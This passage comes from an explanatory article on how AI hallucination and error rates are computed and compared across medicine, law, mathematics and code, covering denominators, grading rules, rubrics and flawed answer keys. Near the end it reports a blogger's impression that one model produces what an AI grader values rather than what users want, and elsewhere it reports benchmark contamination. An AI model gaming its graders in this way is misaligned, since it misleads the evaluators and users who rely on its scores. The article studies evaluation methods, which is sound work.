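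The models overlap only partly. All three studies include GPT-4 in some form, but in different versions, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the legal tools use it. The clinical figure of 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, so it is not the error rate of any one system that a hospital could buy. One set-up produced 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 54 in the worst. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves for comparison, and the total of 450 notes seems to include these.

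### Three ways to treat questions the model declined

Models sometimes decline to answer, and evaluators have to decide how unanswered questions affect the error rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 legal questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30.

- Dividing by all 100 questions gives 10%. This is the chance that a user who asks a question receives a wrong answer.
- Dividing by the 70 attempts gives 14%. This is the chance that an answer is wrong once the user has received one.
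- Dividing by the 40 questions that the model did not answer correctly gives 25%. This is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, uses this denominator.

The last of these rates can rise as a model improves. Suppose the same model gets 90 of 100 mathematics questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Its error rate in mathematics is 5% of all questions and about 5% of attempts, both well below the legal rates. But its errors make up 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly, twice the legal figure. A reader who compared only those last two figures would conclude that the model was worse at mathematics.

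Something similar happens with two of the legal tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six. But Ask Practical Law AI searches a much smaller library, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Leaving those questions out raises the rate to nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI and about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Dividing instead by the questions that each tool did not answer accurately gives about 22% for Ask Practical Law AI and 49% for Lexis+ AI. So the two tools tie on the first measure, Lexis+ AI wins on the second, and Ask Practical Law AI wins on the third. (These figures are approximate, partly because Magesh also classes correct answers without supporting citations as incomplete.)

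Refusals change the ranking in Churilov's study too. The last column below removes them from the denominator:

| Model | Prompts refused | Invented, per package mentioned | Responses with an invented package, per prompt | The same, per prompt not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
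| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per package and the lowest per prompt. It ranks third when refusals are excluded. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Churilov also counts a reply of "none" as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable answers to questions that needed no code.

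### Which errors count

Evaluators also have to decide how bad a mistake must be before it counts. Asgari and colleagues called a hallucination major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major, which is 0.65% of sentences. The formula converts that to 17% of notes, half the figure for all hallucinations. The legal study had no such threshold, so an answer could fail because of a harmless slip.

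Counting only severe errors can also make rates per answer and per claim look alike. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of answers on ChatGPT-style conversations. If an answer made only five claims, a 4.5% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 21% of answers. The two reported rates are probably so close because the rate for answers leaves out minor errors.

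Sometimes the rule counts things that are not mistakes. The public registry doesn't list the modules in Python's built-in standard library, so an evaluator who checks only the registry will mark them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake raised Python error rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. In earlier versions of his study, Churilov relied on outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as errors. Fixing these and other problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

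Omissions are harder to add to an error rate, because there is no sentence in the answer to mark as wrong. Asgari and colleagues counted them in the transcripts. They found that the notes left out content that doctors judged clinically relevant from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. This is only a little over twice the percentage for hallucinations, but the gap per note is wider because transcripts are much longer than notes. There were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. If omissions counted as errors, nearly every note would probably contain one, although only 17% of the omissions were major.

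Counting omissions as errors can change which system looks better. Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript as the model produced slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less, so Djire and colleagues also measured how useful the recommended packages were, with an empty list scoring zero. The legal study counted true answers as correct even if they only partly addressed the question, so its rates leave out most omissions. Under Lu and colleagues' medical rubrics, some omissions counted as hallucinations.

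### What a paper must report

Readers can convert between units only if the paper gives enough counts. These are the ones to look for:

- The number of errors, the number of units and the number of answers. Without all three, a reader can't work out how many units an answer contains.
- The number of answers with at least one error. This removes the need to assume independence.
- Separate counts of right, wrong, incomplete and declined answers, from which a reader can calculate all three denominators.
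- Whether the rate is pooled or averaged over answers, and how empty answers enter it.
- Errors by severity, with omissions listed separately and divided by something suitable.
- All of the above for each model and set-up, since an average may describe none of them.

A file with the marks for every answer would let a reader check most of this. Where a paper gives only totals, the number of errors divided by the number of answers is still an upper limit on the share of answers that contain an error. For the clinical notes, that limit is 42%.

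## Check how short answers, multiple choice and code were marked

Even if two evaluators ask the same questions and divide by the same total, they can publish different error rates, because they may use different rules to decide which answers are wrong. Short answers, exam questions and computer programs have five common rules, all of them automatic:

1. Exact match. A program finds the final answer in the model's text, removes capitals and punctuation, and compares the rest with a stored answer. If the stored answer is "vitamin C", then "Vitamin C." passes and "ascorbic acid" fails.
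2. Symbolic equivalence. A program reads the final answer as a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the stored one. If the stored answer is 1/2, then 0.5 passes.
3. Multiple choice. The model sees the right answer among several wrong ones and passes if it picks the right one.
4. Answer matching. The model answers without seeing any options. A second model then receives the question, the answer and the stored answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same.
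5. Unit tests. A program runs the model's code on prepared inputs and checks the results. The code passes only if every result is as expected.

| Rule | Sound answers it can fail | Bad answers it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Paraphrases, answers with extra words | Right answers from bad reasoning |
| Symbolic equivalence | Expressions that the program cannot read | Right answers from bad reasoning |
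| Multiple choice | Few | Lucky guesses, answers found by elimination |
| Answer matching | Correct answers that differ from the stored one | Vague answers, several answers at once |
| Unit tests | Working code that differs from what the tests expect | Incomplete or badly written code |

Mistakes in the middle column make a published error rate too high, and mistakes in the last column make it too low.

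### Exact match and extra words

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, marked the same answers by two rules. They trained a small language model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, using rewards from another model that never saw the stored answers. They then marked the small model's answers to 3,000 test questions by exact match, and also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare each answer with the stored one. Subtracting their scores from 100% gives these error rates:

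| Small model | Exact match | Model grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 63.0% | 4.5 points |
| Trained with the best reward | 67.8% | 47.9% | 19.9 points |
| Trained with the weakest reward | 90.4% | 62.5% | 27.9 points |

Training with the best reward cut errors by about a quarter when a model graded the answers, but did not reduce them under exact match. The stored answers are short, and the trained model had learned to write longer ones, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the stored answer was "Dr. Socrates". Before training, 2.0% of its answers contained the stored answer plus extra words. Afterwards 17.5% did, and the grader marked nearly all of them correct. Training with the weakest reward doubled the length of the answers without changing their accuracy, and most of them failed exact match.

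Gan and colleagues also tested the grader on easy cases. It passed all 9,144 answers that exactly matched the stored answer and failed all 499 answers that they had moved to the wrong question. When they reworded its instructions, it gave the same label to 97.4% of 500 answers, which shows that its labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

The difference between the two rules ranged from 4.5 to 27.9 points for one small model on one set of questions, so no fixed correction can convert an exact-match error rate into the rate found by marking for meaning. The difference probably varies between domains too, because there are only a few ways to write a number but many ways to state a diagnosis or a legal rule. If evaluators used exact match in both mathematics and law, a model that knew both equally well would look worse at law.

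### Guessing and elimination in multiple choice

Multiple choice usually errs in the other direction. Suppose that a model could answer a share $k$ of the questions without seeing the options, and that on the rest it guesses among the $m$ options it cannot rule out. Its error rate is then

$$(1-k)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If $k$ is 60%, the model gets 40% of the questions wrong without options, 30% with four options, and 20% if it can always rule out two of the four.

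Models can sometimes find the right option without reading the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a widely used test covering many subjects, where chance would give 25%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance would give 10%. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder because it has ten options instead of four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones, and they may be easy to recognise as machine-written. These results show that the options contain clues, but not how much a model uses them in an ordinary test, because Chandak and colleagues trained theirs specifically to find them.

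Some models also do better when the right answer has a particular letter. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of the same Mistral model on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. The first got 109 right and the second 113, but the first was about 30 percentage points better than the second when the answer was A, and the second was about 35 points better when it was C.

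An evaluator can read a model's multiple-choice answer by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each option, and the method affects the results. In tests of 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that success depended more on whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D when they scored the letters. In a larger analysis of 1,348 models, they estimated how much this kind of dependence contributed to each model's score. Two of the models had totals that differed by only 14 questions out of 5,761, but removing this contribution moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

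This affects comparisons between domains because exam formats differ. MedQA, a medical benchmark based on licensing exams, is multiple choice. AIME, an American mathematics competition that evaluators often use, asks for a number. A model with equal ability in both fields would have a lower error rate on MedQA because it could sometimes guess the right option.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and using answer matching instead. To test this, they took a small model's answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and marked them in several ways. They measured how well each way agreed with the correct marks using Scott's π:

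$$\pi = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the share of answers on which two sets of marks agree, and $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if half of the answers pass in each set, $A_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 85% of answers gives a π of 0.7.

| Marking method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
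| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 marks free answers without the stored answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches free answers to the stored answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches free answers to the stored answer | 0.98 |

When multiple choice gave the wrong mark, it was too generous in 85% of cases. A marking method can also get the average about right while marking many individual answers wrong. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π of 0.43 means that it gave the wrong mark on more than a quarter of the questions. Its overly generous and overly harsh marks happened to cancel out, which might not happen in another domain.

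The reference marks for MATH came from a program that checks symbolic equivalence, so on these questions answer matching only reproduced what a program could already do. A harder test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which both have answers in words. People marked 800 answers using web searches and calculators, and recent models agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. But the questions covered too many specialist subjects for people to mark without relying on the stored answers, so if a stored answer was wrong, people and models would have made the same mistake.

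Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best models scored about 60%. It also changed the rankings on MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably and some small commercial models built for chat rose. These models are now old, but the finding is about the format, and a test that looks nearly solved in multiple choice may still be hard without the options.

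But many exam questions, such as "Which of the following is a valid defence?", have no single answer without their options. Chandak and colleagues therefore kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had one correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions overall and left a set weighted more heavily toward science, technology and mathematics. In GPQA-Diamond, which is all science, 126 of the 198 questions remained.

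The remedy therefore works better in some domains than in others, and it can hide a real difference between them. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% on questions with one definite answer and 30% on other questions. If 70% of physics questions and 30% of legal questions have one definite answer, the model's overall error rate is 16% in physics and 24% in law. On the questions the filter keeps, it is 10% in both.

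Answer matching has other limits. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The method also needs a recent model as the grader, since older ones matched answers poorly. It cannot mark translations, summaries or legal advice, which have no single correct answer and usually need a rubric.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

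Exact match and symbolic equivalence check only the final answer. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by noticing a pattern in small cases, without proving that the pattern always holds.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires complete proofs. The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added others later. Two experts marked each solution out of seven points. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and most models scored under 5%. Leading models of the time matched top human competitors on contests such as AIME, which ask only for a final answer. But the olympiad problems are also much harder, so the gap reflects both the marking and the questions.

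One model's solution suggests that training for final answers can also affect how models write proofs. The problem was to find all positive integers with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewards a single answer in a box.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, made a cleaner comparison by marking both final answers and proofs on the same problems. They took 112 problems with final answers, collected solutions in which the final answer was right, and had experienced olympiad competitors judge the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

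The judges also made mistakes. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs in the wider collection, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges rejected 5% of valid proofs, that could explain much of Gemini's loss but only a small part of o3's.

Suppose two models each get 10% of final answers wrong. If 8% of the first model's correct answers have invalid proofs, its error rate is 17% when proofs are marked too. If 30% of the second model's do, its error rate is 37%. An evaluator who compares final-answer marks in mathematics with expert marks in law will understate the error rate in mathematics relative to law, by an amount that depends on the model. The final-answer rate may still be the right one for a user who needs only the number, but a lawyer usually needs the reasoning too.

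The low proof scores of 2025 are out of date. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where examiners mark complete proofs. However, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that proof marking still relies mainly on experts and is expensive to do at scale. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to keep using final answers.

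### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen, and the changed code must pass both. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

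A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look at more than whether the code passes tests. In 2025, METR reviewed 15 of an agent's solutions and found none ready to merge, although 4 had passed the tests. Three of these four did their main job correctly, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one. So most of the solutions that passed were unfinished rather than wrong. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were METR's own staff, not the projects' maintainers.

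METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. All but 31 of the model-written changes had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

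That 68% is a baseline for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If they would accept a model's work on 34% of problems, its raw error rate is 66%, but METR would divide 34% by 68% and give it an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 points lower than their scores on the automatic tests, compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

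Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Whether bad style counts as an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

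The human baseline is the most useful part of this study for comparing domains. If experts reject 40% of a model's legal memos, that figure is hard to interpret unless they have also marked memos by competent lawyers without knowing who wrote them. It also isn't directly comparable with a unit-test error rate in programming, because unit tests are a much easier standard to meet.

### Tests that reject working code

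Unit tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests checked three faults that the original developers had fixed together, but the description covered only one.

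OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI did not check. By contrast, when METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 problems. Both results can be true, because a test that would reject some working solutions does not affect the score if the model's solution is wrong anyway.

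Strict tests can also reward memorization. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, so a model that relied only on the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the setting from a later version of the software.

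OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. Some tests reject working code, while others pass incomplete fixes because they check too little. The best models' pass rate on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken problems therefore don't all count as failures, because if 30% of the problems are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

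Adding tests catches only some of the bad code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studied SWE-Gym, a collection of programming problems for training models. Models from two families judged solutions that had passed the tests and wrote short programs to show where the solutions went wrong, identifying 484 bad ones. The best of these programs became new tests, which rejected only 264 of the 484. So even in programming, which is easier to check than law, a model that learns from the original tests can be rewarded for bad code.

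### Wrong answer keys

All of these rules depend on a stored answer or a set of tests, and the share of bad ones differs between subjects. For their 2024 paper *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and released the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. These errors included unclear questions as well as wrong stored answers. In its audits, OpenAI found that newer tests also have this problem, and that it can be large even in programming.

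Suppose that a share $w$ of the stored answers is wrong, that a model's true error rate is $e$, and that the model never matches a wrong stored answer by chance. Its published error rate is then

$$P = (1-w)e + w$$

If a model has a true error rate of 5% in two subjects, but 1% of the stored answers are wrong in one subject and 20% in the other, its published error rates would be 6% and 24%. A better model, with a true error rate of 1% in both subjects, would have published rates of 2% and 21%. The difference between the subjects comes entirely from the answer keys, and it does not shrink as models improve.

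The formula assumes that every wrong answer in the key makes a correct response fail. But a model may share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, or may have seen the key in training, and so pass with a wrong answer. An evaluator can correct for both kinds of mistake by auditing a random sample of questions in each subject to estimate how often each happens. Checking only the questions that models fail, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, would miss every wrong answer that was marked correct.

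## Check how rubrics and experts marked open answers

Evaluators either mark open answers, such as legal memos and treatment plans, against a rubric or ask experts to judge each answer as a whole. Both methods usually produce a percentage. Subtracting that percentage from 100 doesn't give a figure comparable to an error rate from mathematics or programming, because the two measure different things.

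### How a rubric score is built

The writer of a rubric lists things that an answer might do and gives each one a weight in points. Good things earn points, and faults carry negative points. A grader decides which criteria fit the answer, adds up their points and divides by the most that a perfect answer could earn:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the criterion fits the answer and 0 if it does not.

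As an invented example, suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for ordinary wear, and what to do about it. A grader marks the model's answer like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Fits the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the landlord may not keep the deposit for ordinary wear | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Advises asking for the money in writing | +4 | Yes | 4 |
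| Mentions the small claims court | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Asks which state the tenant lives in | +2 | No | 0 |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer earns 14 of 20 possible points, or 70%. It fails under a strict rule that allows no serious error, because the tenant may quote the invented law to a judge, but passes under a lenient rule that requires only a correct main point. If a model answered 100 questions this way, its rubric score would be 70%, but its error rate would be 100% under the strict rule and 0% under the lenient one, so subtracting the rubric score from 100% would not give the error rate under either rule.

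An answer with nothing false in it can get the same score. If the model had left out the small claims court and cited no law, it would still have earned 14 points. The score also depends on what the rubric's writer thought to include. Adding a 5-point criterion for plain language, which the answer meets, would raise its score from 70% to 76%.

Evaluators then average the scores, which hides how much they vary from answer to answer. One model might score 70% on every answer, while another scores 100% on 70% of them and zero on the rest. If an answer needs 90% to be usable, the first model fails every time and the second fails 30% of the time.

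When a rubric includes negative points, an answer with enough faults can score below zero. Some evaluators clip such scores, replacing them with zero. Suppose two answers score 80% and −60%. Their average is 10%, but if the evaluator clips each answer before averaging, it is 40%. Clipping each answer separately makes a model that occasionally gives very harmful answers look much better.

Subtracting a rubric score from one gives the share of points that a model failed to earn, not an error rate. To get an error rate, an evaluator has to choose a rule for what counts as failure and apply it to each answer.

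Some evaluators already fail an answer for a single serious fault. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA gives zero on its main pass rate to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, had freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 real jobs and sort them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a model had to meet every critical criterion to complete a job. Results under such rules are closer to an error rate, although Upwork's still depend on which criteria the freelancers called critical.

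### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine. A group of 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries a weight from −10 to +10. OpenAI lets individual answers score below zero and clips only the final average.

A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI checked its decisions against those of physicians who had marked the same answers. It used macro F1, which combines how well a grader recognises met criteria with how well it recognises unmet ones. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, where 1 is perfect and random marking scores roughly 0.5.

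Physicians did not agree closely with each other, so that result is not as poor as it looks. When OpenAI scored each physician against the others in the same way, GPT-4.1 beat the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. The model grader is therefore about as reliable as a single physician, who is not very reliable on these questions. The check covered only 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer sends someone with an emergency to hospital. Physicians wrote most of the other criteria for one specific conversation each, and those may be easier or harder for a model to mark.

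The same 34 criteria make up a version called HealthBench Consensus, which applies each of them only to conversations where several physicians agreed that it mattered. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that leading models of early 2025 handled badly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights from August 2025, shows how much the choice of version matters:

| Version | Conversations | Score | 100% minus the score |
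|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3,671 | About 90% | 10% |
| Full | 5,000 | About 58% | 42% |
| Hard | 1,000 | About 30% | 70% |

A reader who took the last column as an error rate could report that this one model is wrong about medicine 10%, 42% or 70% of the time. The versions differ in how hard the conversations are and in what the criteria require. The consensus criteria cover essentials, while the full rubrics also give points for many details that an acceptable answer could leave out.

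OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers. Those written without a model's help scored about 13% on average. Physicians tend to write short replies, and a rubric with many criteria gives more points to long ones that cover everything, so this score doesn't mean they are wrong 87% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 58.3% on the full set and 36.6% on the hard set are difficult to compare with older results. OpenAI's o3 scored about 60% and 32% in 2025. A change in how OpenAI runs or scores the benchmark is a more likely explanation for the similar full-set scores than a lack of progress in more than a year. Scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different grading protocols.

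### Rubrics in law and finance

PRBench, released in 2025 by the data company Scale AI, is a similar benchmark for law and finance. Its 182 contributors were lawyers, financial analysts and other professionals with at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, along with 19,356 grading criteria, or about 18 per task. On the hard subsets, the best scores at release were 39% in finance and 37% in law.

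Comparing that 37% with GPT-6 Astra's 58.3% on the full HealthBench gives a difference of 21 points between medicine and law. Using the 36.6% from HealthBench Hard instead reduces the difference to less than one point. Neither comparison is sound, because GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in the PRBench release and the two hard subsets may not be equally hard. The lawyers may also have set a higher standard than the physicians, or given more weight to details. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities from a real difference in ability.

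An all-or-nothing rule can turn moderate rubric scores into a pass rate near zero. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of long professional assignments, on which nearly every model scored 0% in both finance and law. In the finance assignment, models had to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, so the tasks were probably much harder than PRBench's. But a model that earned a third of the points on every task would also have a pass rate of zero if passing required nearly all the points. When every model scores zero in two domains, the test also cannot show which is harder.

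### How the rubric's format affects a model grader

A model grader can give different scores to the same answers if an evaluator changes the layout of the rubric. For the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this on four sets of answers that people had already scored: school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They gave five models the rubrics in several formats:

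- The single format puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score.
- The list format asks about each item separately, with a yes or no, and adds up the results.
- The decomposed format splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- In the rewritten format, a model first expands the rubric with more detailed instructions and examples.
- In the optimised format, software adjusts the prompt until it works well on synthetic examples.

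Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the same model that grades HealthBench:

| Format | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| List | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Decomposed | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
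| Rewritten | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Optimised | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Format made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 on the biology questions but a very large one on harmful requests. An evaluator who checked a format in one domain would have learned little about how it works in another.

The table also gives an upper limit on the error in a published average. The grader's average can't differ from the human average by more than the average distance between their scores, and it will differ by less if some of the grader's marks are too high and others too low. On harmful requests, the model grader's average could be off by at most 9.8 points with the single format and 46.9 points with the optimised one.

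Dev and colleagues recommend the single format, which reduced the error by 9 to 25 points relative to weaker grading models, not relative to the other formats. The best format may depend on the grader. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an average error of 26.3% on the biology questions with the single format and 15.5% with the list. HealthBench's grader checks one criterion at a time, which is closest to the list format. All five models in Dev and colleagues' study are now old, and newer graders may be less sensitive to layout.

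Agreement between graders also depends on the number of possible marks. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen 2.5-72B mark students' short science answers. It gave the same mark as people 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, but 57% of the time when choosing among five categories. Some drop is inevitable, because two graders are less likely to agree by luck with more options. But Cohen's kappa, which like Scott's π subtracts the agreement expected by chance, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

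When grading with five categories, the model was generally more lenient than people and often marked irrelevant answers partially correct. If other graders do the same, partial credit will raise scores in domains where evaluators use it, but not in mathematics evaluations graded only as right or wrong.

### Blind comparison and absolute standards

Experts can also mark an answer without a rubric. In a blind comparison, an expert picks the better of two pieces of work without knowing who made them. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals used this method to compare a model's work with another professional's. The result is a win rate, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an error rate either, because a model may lose to an excellent accountant without making any mistakes or beat a careless one despite making several.

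Under an absolute standard, a grader judges whether the work is good enough. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an expert tested models on his own tasks and counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, falls between the two methods. Scale AI defines its main measure as the share of projects on which experts judge the model's work at least as good as the human standard.

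Epoch AI, a research group, has since extended that first attempt into a collection of its staff's regular tasks. Staff mark the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of these criteria in the October 2026 round. The paper still counts every task as failed, because an employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it.

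*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Subtracting these scores from 100% would give error rates of 35% and 18%, but the employee standard gives 100% for both. Some failures become passes under a lower standard, because two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor.

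The 100% failure rate also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but like other filters based on a model's failures, it raises the failure rate.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines automatic scores from many benchmarks, but hand grading put them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had been close on both measures. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and the two tied at 65% in the October round of hand grading. An index that predicts expert judgement well for one pair of models may therefore fail for the next pair.

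One possible reason is that developers now train models against model graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi thinks Astra 6.2 is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and Epoch's tasks may suit Claude better. But Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on models alone to grade this kind of work.

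### Time and access to references

The errors graders find depend partly on how long they spend on each answer and what they can look up. In GDPval, expert graders spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. The non-expert graders in RAND's study spent about six minutes on each essay and five on each biology answer. A grader with five minutes can judge whether an answer is clear and seems plausible, but probably can't check its sources.

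Dev and colleagues also told their non-expert graders not to search the web, because the model graders had no web access. This made the comparison fair, but it probably also made the people less accurate. GPT-4.1 matched or slightly beat the non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the result might have been different if the non-experts had been able to look things up.

Graders need to consult more sources in some domains than in others. A clinician can check a discharge summary against the original letter with only those two documents, while a lawyer checking a legal memo may have to search a large database and read several judgments. If evaluators allow ten minutes for each, they will find a larger share of the errors in medicine than in law, and the AI's error rate in medicine will look too high relative to its error rate in law.

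### How often experts agree

As with the olympiad judges, agreement between experts shows how far a single expert's mark can be trusted. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on the public subset of tasks. OpenAI's model grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

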